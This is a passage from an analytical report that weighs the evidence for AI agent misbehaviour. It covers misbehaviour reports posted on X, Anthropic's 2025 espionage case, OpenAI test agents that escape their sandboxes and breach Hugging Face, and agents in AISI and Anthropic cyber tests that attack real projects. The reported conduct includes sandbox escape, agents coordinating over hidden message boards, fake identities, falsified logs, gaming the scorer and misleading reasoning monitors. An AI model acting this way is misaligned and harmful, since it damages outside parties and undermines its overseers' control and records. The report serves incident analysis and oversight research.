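$N$ rose 4.9-fold. If the 1.7-fold rise in related posts came entirely from people being more willing to post, a factor of $4.9/1.7 \approx 2.9$ remains to be explained. If the use of agents had nearly tripled, that would account for the rest without any change in the rate of misbehaviour.

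The study did not measure the use of agents. It could plausibly have tripled in four months, because OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and several companies released new coding models over the winter. The two comparison figures don't show whether it did, because they measure how much people talked about AI. That talk can include complaints about chatbots from people who don't run agents and so couldn't lose a database to one.

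Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a growth curve to the daily counts and found a rise of about 47% a month. When they adjusted for the volume of both kinds of posts, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. At that rate, the counts would multiply by about 2.6 over the 120 days between the middle of the first month and the middle of the last. Greater discussion of AI could therefore explain much of the increase, but not all of it.

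The rise was certainly not due to chance. If nothing had changed, the probability of so large a difference in the daily counts would be less than one in 100 billion. But a significance test can't show whether use, misbehaviour or reporting changed, and according to the study, any of them could have.

Publicity may have increased reporting. The Matplotlib attack and the deletion of Yue's emails both became big stories in the final month. Merging the posts about each story prevented double counting, but it did not correct for the effect of publicity on other users, who now had a reason to post their own experiences and a good idea of what evidence to include.

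### The comparison with drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their data by comparing it with the Yellow Card scheme, which patients and doctors in the UK use to report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. A single report may be wrong, since a headache after taking a pill can have another cause, but many reports together can reveal a real problem.

A trend in unreliable reports is still informative if the share of false ones stays about the same. If 40% of the study's incidents were false throughout, the true ones rose from 39 to 191, which is still a 4.9-fold increase. If the false share grew from 40% to 70%, the true ones rose only from 39 to about 96, a 2.5-fold increase. Using one model to score the whole period helps because its scoring standards probably did not drift, but the mix of posts may have changed.

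The regulator can also get information that a study of X can't, by asking a doctor for more details and comparing the reports with the number of prescriptions. People who fill in a Yellow Card also have no audience to gain, unlike people on X, where a frightening screenshot can bring thousands of followers. Even with these advantages, the regulator warns that the number of reports can't be used to calculate how common a side effect is.

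The comparison better supports using posts for early warning. In one incident, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account to keep posting. A few reports like that would give developers a specific behaviour to look for in their own records, even if they didn't know how many agents were in use or how many users had stayed silent.

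### Retellings and later counts

The study says that incidents "are increasing sharply", but also that its method cannot determine how inclined models are to scheme. Some retellings left out that limitation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* presented a count of posts as a tendency, and gave the number of transcripts as 18,000 instead of 183,420.

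The OECD's incident monitor recorded the press coverage itself as an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* includes an AI-generated explanation that the "700 cases of misbehavior confirm realized harm", but the explanation for another article about the same study reads "no direct harm has been reported". One model was classifying journalists' descriptions of another model's scores, and nobody had checked the original events.

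The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now keeps a running count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory. In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* reported more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 for July, up 93.67%, which implies about 158 in June.

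But the original study had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, which is slightly more per day than in July. July can be a record only if the observatory has changed how it counts. If the method is the same, reports roughly halved between March and June and then recovered. If they had continued to grow by 47% a month, there would have been nearly 2,000 in July. The later figures therefore give little support for a steady climb, and one month's doubling should not cause much alarm by itself.

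The observatory thinks it is missing many incidents. According to Eastern Eye, most of this year's cases came from software developers, and each depended on someone noticing the problem and posting about it on X. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, far more than the public knew about. This suggests the totals from X are too low, even if some of the incidents in them are false.

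METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by contrast, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke such behaviour. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's system cards), and received two anonymously from companies. Twenty-five of the 44 involved both deception and going beyond the task.

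METR has the full transcripts for its own 18 cases, so it can check what the agents were told. The published cases often come with very little detail, and METR cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose. Its list can't show a rate or a trend either. But none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so the companies could have caught every one by routinely checking their records.

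## Intrusions attributed to AI agents: the 2025 espionage campaign and Hugging Face

Two well-known claims that AI agents had carried out computer intrusions were based on companies' records of what people asked an AI model to do and what intruders did in hacked systems. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it.

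### What "80 to 90%" counted

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a few of them.

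The operators built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work. A person started each attack by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, but a person had to approve the break-in, approve the use of stolen passwords to get further into the systems, and decide which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each attack needed a person at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points".

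Anthropic was inconsistent about what the 80 to 90% was a percentage of. In the full report it is mostly a share of "tactical" work, and the human share is 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the online summary it is a share of "the campaign". Anthropic said it had based the estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. Different ways of counting give very different answers:

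| What is counted | Claude's share |
| --- | --- |
| Requests, set against human decisions (say 2,000 against 6) | Over 99% |
| Time spent, in the two examples Anthropic gave | 86% to 99% |
| Working hours, including building the framework (say 100 for Claude, 5 for reviewers, 160 for programmers) | 38% |
| Final decisions on whom to attack and what to take | None |

The second row uses Anthropic's figures. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The numbers in the first and third rows are invented, but the third row addresses a real omission. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this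 was the hardest part of the whole system.

Anthropic also could not have known the total amount of work, because it saw only what passed through Claude. Any time the operators spent reading stolen files or using other software would not appear in its records.

Anthropic reported that at its peak the operation sent Claude thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than anyone could type. (It first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in the summary and corrected this the next day.) The full report cites this tempo as proof of an autonomous model rather than "interactive assistance". But a program can send several requests a second after one click from a person, so the speed shows that software was issuing the requests but doesn't show who had decided on the next stage of the attack.

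The hours of activity are more revealing. Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein offered this as a clue to who the attackers were, but it also means the operation probably needed its human operators, since activity largely stopped outside their working hours. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was active for 59 hours without a break for sleep.

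### What the critics asked for

The most common complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic could check the story. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the company had published no indicators of compromise (traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own systems). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn, a security specialist who wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit" for much the same reason. Anthropic had also not named the attackers' tools. Klein replied that the company was sharing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements to exchange such information.

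Indicators would have helped defenders and made it easier to confirm that the attacks had happened, but they would have done little to settle how autonomous the attacks were, since an internet address doesn't show whether a person approved what came from it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for more useful evidence. She wrote that outsiders still did not know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had made things up, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Prompts and records of failures would have shown much of this. Dan Tentler, the co-founder of a security company, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

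Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". A company that sells AI gains from stories about its AI's capabilities, which is a reason to want the logs. But a marketing department would probably have left out Anthropic's admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. As a result, the attackers had to check everything Claude told them.

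Tentler also doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* went further, having found that agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input. That claim about capability now looks wrong. It was also less of a challenge to Anthropic than it seemed, because Anthropic had described human input at every major step. Klein himself said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

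Anthropic's account is believable if it means that a few people used Claude to do the work of a larger team. The phrase "without substantial human intervention" in its summary suggests a smaller human role, but people decided to spy, chose the victims and could have stopped each attack at several points.

### What Hugging Face could see

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had gained access to some of its internal datasets and credentials, such as passwords. The company wrote that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and the company had a log of more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived computing environments.

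This was good evidence that software was doing the hacking. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or who had set it up. It assumed there was an attacker who had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely available one without restrictions, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations".

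The log was not enough evidence for the words "end to end". If a person had named Hugging Face as the target and approved five decisions along the way, as in the 2025 campaign, the company's computers might have recorded much the same events. Hugging Face turned out to be right about the agents, but on July 16 it could not have ruled out that a person was directing them.

The intruder's purpose was also hard to infer from outside. Hugging Face wrote about separating real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests that someone was trying to distract its staff. But Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions recovered in the company's later reconstruction had failed, so some of the supposed decoys may have been unsuccessful attempts. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, noticed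 that the agent had made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result, and concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". This was a sensible conclusion about the agent's actions, but it didn't explain why the agent was there.

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion partly from logs the agent had left on an outside computing service. It used these logs to recover the agent's actions, which ran from July 9 to July 13. A more careful intruder might not have left the logs behind.

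### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The models were supposed to work in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet, but they escaped and searched for material that would help them pass. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that Hugging Face had described the intrusion from the victim's side and that OpenAI added what Hugging Face couldn't.

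The announcement included the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives a less flattering account. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and at first nobody saw a connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account during its own investigation.

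This match is some of the best evidence in the case. Two companies kept separate records for different reasons, and both contain the same credentials, server and account. This evidence does not depend on a guess about OpenAI's motives. A false confession is hard to imagine in any case, since the company had to shut down a family of research models and explain why it had not noticed the attack for a week.

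They establish whose agents broke in. Finding out whether a person had sent the agents required reading their instructions, messages and reasoning traces, which only OpenAI had.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three researchers from AI safety organisations examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out on the same day as OpenAI's report and has 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

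The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of that selection in a draft, and OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, meant to catch every agent that had communicated through a certain shared server. After removing the overlap, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

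OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. This period excluded the earlier training in which similar behaviour had appeared, and the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not collect data directly from OpenAI's computers or question the main model, which OpenAI had blocked access to.

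OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only thirty of the more than a hundred passages of raw reasoning in their private version, and cut some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators wrote that, except where noted in the text, it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. The objection has some merit. The investigators took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models that they valued at roughly $400,000. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

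The length of the transcripts was also a difficulty. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case it played down an obviously deceptive act by the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

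The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments aimed at an automated scorer rather than at people. But this is a new problem for anyone who relies on an activity log, because the agents themselves had been trying to edit the record. In the Rathbun case, the worry was that the operator might edit it.

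### Who told the agents to attack

Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Each agent's instructions were to use a specific flaw in a specific program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not include attacking Hugging Face.

The later instructions came from other agents. Around 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately but had found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal server that OpenAI provided for installing software. One agent became a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about 10% of the work assignments posted there. Roughly 700 agents later took part in the attack.

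The investigators could trace how the attack began. On July 9, an agent found a restricted Hugging Face dataset that looked useful and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Another agent found some on the public internet the next day. Early on July 11, the same agent discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds of agents had left other projects to join the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having high-level access across several.

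To see how complete their data were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The test also helps check for human involvement, because a person running the attack through the board would have left messages that no agent wrote. A few messages remained untraced, and the transcripts lacked up to a tenth of what the agents did on the board, so one stray message from a person could have gone unnoticed. But the early steps all have an agent's reasoning attached, and no step needs a person to explain it. In the Matplotlib case, by contrast, the operator's messages were missing, so a single order could have explained everything.

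The agents' reasoning traces also refer to the limits of their instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." A reasoning trace may not reveal why a model acts, but this one is consistent with the instructions that the investigators described. Another agent, not a human, then gave a direction by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

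It is clearer that nobody ordered the agents to do this than why they did it. In July OpenAI said the models wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, so most had both motives. A model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The uncertainty about motive doesn't affect the conclusion that nobody gave the order.

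The effort was also unnecessary. The agents had worked out the correct flags within hours, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. A human attacker who wanted the flags submitted would have had no reason to go on to Hugging Face.

### The choices people did make

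OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". This claim is well supported, but people had made many of the decisions that led to the attack.

OpenAI staff chose a test that requires models to hack, and ran it without some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for the public, to measure the models' full capabilities. They launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days. They had trained the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI found that during training it had also rewarded some prying into test systems, a behaviour that later got out of control.

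Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, there were 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had a lot of time to look for ways to cheat.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity knocked out the shared server on July 4. OpenAI repaired the server, closed the route the company had found, and restarted the tests on July 7.

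All of this matters for assigning blame, and OpenAI deserves a good deal of it. It does not make anyone at OpenAI a hidden operator. Setting the decisions beside those in the 2025 campaign shows the difference:

| Decision | 2025 espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall goal | People wanted secrets | People wanted test results |
| Safeguards | The attackers deceived the model to get past them | OpenAI had reduced them for the test |
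| Choice of victim | People | Agents |
| Going ahead with the break-in | People approved it | Agents |
| Using stolen or leaked credentials | People approved their use on further systems | Agents |
| What data to take | People had the final say | Agents |

The training limits how far the findings apply to other models. Wijk and colleagues understood that the main model was not built to demonstrate bad behaviour, though this is one of the places where OpenAI removed some context. About 5% of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one already available to the public. An agent with ordinary safeguards, a solvable task and no way of reaching other agents might well have behaved differently.

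Unlike the reports on X, this case comes with some idea of how many agents did not misbehave. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents launched. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour. The agents were copies of two models and were urging each other on, so they are closer to one case with many participants than to 533 separate ones. (The pattern is not unique to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents, and link to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute.)

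### The sceptic's mistake

No human attacker had sent the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, but it was reasonable on July 16 to assume that one had. Every earlier intrusion of this kind had a person behind it, including the one Anthropic had reported eight months before. A careful reader might have put the chance of a human attacker at 95%. The 17,000 events should barely have changed that estimate, because an agent directed by a person would have produced about as many.

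Treating the 95% as certainty would have been a worse mistake. Someone who had learned from the Turk, Nate and the Carlin special that there is always a person inside could have dismissed the early reports as hype, or searched for a criminal gang that did not exist. Hugging Face's staff took the agents seriously but partly made the second mistake, because they assumed that an attacker was behind them, though they admitted that they did not know which model the agents ran on. The agents were in fact inside a well-known company that did not know what they were doing.

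The assumption also affects how people respond. If there had been a human attacker, the remedy would have been to find and stop that person, but here it was to shut down the tests, isolate the agents properly and change how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems a fair description of what agents can now do without anyone asking them to.

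The intrusion also shows that agents running on mid-2026 models can manage a long attack without human help. It is not evidence that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the September 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic would still have to publish more of its records to show that.

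## Safety tests that reached real people and companies

Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic (on July 30, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, on August 4) disclosed that agents in their own tests had attacked outsiders. Both organisations had the agents' instructions and transcripts, so nobody had to guess whether a hidden operator was giving orders. It was harder to tell how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from how people had set up the tests.

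### AISI's test and its results

AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI let the agents use the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure everything the models could do.

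On July 28 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found that an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a diagram of the episode from AISI's technical paper. The agent had searched GitHub for words related to its task and picked a project it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It invented a second user to endorse the code and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

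AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate decisions to misbehave. KC, a reader who summarised the technical paper in a comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), counted seven in the worst run. An agent that has decided to get bad code accepted by deception will need a false identity, a second to back it up, and messages to the maintainers. If AISI had counted every email separately, the total would have been higher for the same behaviour.

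Runs are a better unit, but they also affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found these and used them.

This matters for comparing the two models. If the 78 runs had been independent and the models equally likely to misbehave, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of the ten bad runs by chance only about 2% of the time. But suppose, hypothetically, that five of its nine bad runs went wrong only because the agent found something another agent had left behind. Without those five, the count would be 4 bad runs in 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 for the other model, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI sensibly claims only that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and says it can't yet tell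 how likely it is elsewhere.

### What the testers contributed

AISI acknowledged that in some runs it had given the agent the wrong task prompt, which made it seem that no solution existed within the intended limits. KC says that AISI had accidentally used the older range's instructions in the newer, harder one. AISI also acknowledged that it had left internet access open without any monitoring designed to watch the test live, and that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people instead of computers). It said that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

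AISI lists the agent's persistence as another cause, but people had encouraged that too. According to KC, the standing instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

We know this because AISI published the exact prompt. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls for more prompts to be published in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), because they help to distinguish a model's behaviour from limits that people specified badly. Schneier read AISI's prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

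That fairly describes how the agents used the internet, but it seems too generous about the fake reviewer. No prompt can list every kind of fraud, and a person hired to test a network wouldn't assume they could deceive strangers just because nobody had forbidden it. GitHub also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses in the same article that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. The runs partly support both views. AISI's set-up made the attacks possible and probably made them more likely, but it did not force the agents to attack anyone. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned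 action in 34 of its 43 runs, although it had the same internet access and AISI had not banned anything in those runs either.

AISI argues that the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. This means that agents didn't need an apparently impossible task to start attacking outsiders. The fault may still have made misbehaviour more likely. If agents had misbehaved in 6 of 20 runs with the wrong prompt and 3 of 23 with the right one (again, invented numbers), the rate would have been more than twice as high with the wrong prompt. A correctly instructed run is also weaker evidence if its agent had found another agent's messages. The best evidence would come from correctly instructed runs that started before any of those messages appeared.

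### Whether the agent thought the people were real

AISI can't say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. After a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and then used its second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A summary of its reasoning describes delaying the second post by a few minutes so that the posts would not look coordinated.

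This is strong evidence that the agent was planning to mislead whoever read the posts. But it might have planned the same way if it thought its readers were characters in the exercise. It had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task, so it may well have made the same mistake about the readers.

The record is also imperfect because AISI had only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a second, smaller Anthropic model. AISI warned that these summaries may be less faithful than the original reasoning, according to the law firm Lowenstein. The Record reports that the smaller model once appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. A hurried reader could mistake this for hesitation by Mythos 5.

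### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a single target. The test's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website, and Claude attacked the real company. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research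 model broke into a company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. By July 30 Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Three months without a complaint was therefore very weak evidence that the tests were safe. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real targets when it can reach them, because many of the other runs may never have given it the chance.

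The human error was almost the reverse of AISI's. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed that everything it found was part of the exercise.

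In a follow-up in September, Anthropic regretted having made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the agent itself had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with changes:

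| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did in the replays |
| --- | --- |
| Stronger signs of a real system, just before it committed to its plan | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
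| A reminder to stay within the task, immediately before the next step | Stopped in 90% |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |

Anthropic's false statement seems to explain only part of Mythos 5's behaviour. If the model had attacked only because it believed the statement, it should have attacked less once it began to have doubts. Its attacks decreased only when Anthropic left no doubt that the statement was false. Anthropic now describes the model as reckless and biased in how it read the evidence.

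The reminders also bear on the instruction that AISI left out. A ban on involving outsiders would probably have helped, but AISI's worst run lasted more than 34 hours, and one sentence at the start might have lost its effect long before the end. (It might also have worked better than Anthropic's reminders, which came when the agent was already misbehaving.)

The research model stopped its attack, but this looks less reassuring than it did in July because the model continued in most replays. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. AISI has also been searching its old tests and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

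OpenAI models made the same mistake as Opus 4.7. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI models with accidental internet access had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. This is good evidence that the design of the test contributed. It is weaker evidence that all such models share a tendency to do this, because both cases involved the same test builder and the same kind of error.

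Deliberate simulations give a better idea of models' tendencies. Anthropic built a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. In this copy, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. But newer models are not reliably safer in this respect. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Before doing harm, the models in Anthropic's copy always said that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the percentages may not carry over to real targets.

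METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI had not allowed. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too, and that the two were still settling the scope.

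### Records that an agent can alter

When someone challenged its code in public, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Someone who visited the project's page later might have seen an innocent-looking proposal, one person complaining about it and another defending it. GitHub's public record was the best evidence outsiders had in the Matplotlib case, but in this case the agent had rewritten part of the record.

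AISI could reconstruct what happened because it had its own transcripts and logs of the traffic leaving its machines. It reports that no agent tried to attack its systems, so the agents probably had not tampered with the transcripts or the traffic logs. GitHub's records alone would have been less useful, since Tor hid where the agent was connecting from. Account names did not reliably show which agent had acted, because several agents had used the same accounts. Lowenstein recommends keeping logs that an agent can't change, and asking whether an agent needs to edit anything that could later become evidence.

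A reasoning trace needs the same caution, because the agent writes that too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. These monitors would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A separate list of the outside systems the agent contacted would not have depended on the agent's account.

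AISI and GitHub took down what the agents had left behind, which protected other users but also removed the public copy of the evidence. Anyone reviewing the incident now has to rely on whatever copies the two organisations kept.

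## What a report of agent misbehaviour should establish

In nearly all the disputed cases, from the Turk to the Matplotlib attack, outsiders could see what the machine did but not what people were doing for it or telling it to do. Studying the output more closely rarely helped, because a good chess move or an angry blog post looks much the same whoever decided on it. When a case was settled, the deciding evidence usually showed what people had done: a former operator's confession, the transcript of the TaskRabbit test, New York University's statement that PromptLock was its own, or the instructions that OpenAI showed to outside investigators.

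The cases differ in who held that evidence and whether they wanted to share it. Maelzel made his living by keeping it secret. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its transcript, but few people read it. OpenAI had the records and took a week to connect them with the break-in. Moltbook's records were scattered among thousands of owners, and outsiders don't know whether MJ Rathbun's operator still has any. A good reporting standard would show readers which evidence is missing, though no standard would make a fraudster reveal it.

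### Tracing an incident back to its causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators follow an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the supervision and company policies behind it. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors are in place before anyone uses the agent, such as its training, its system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too much access or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. (The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.)

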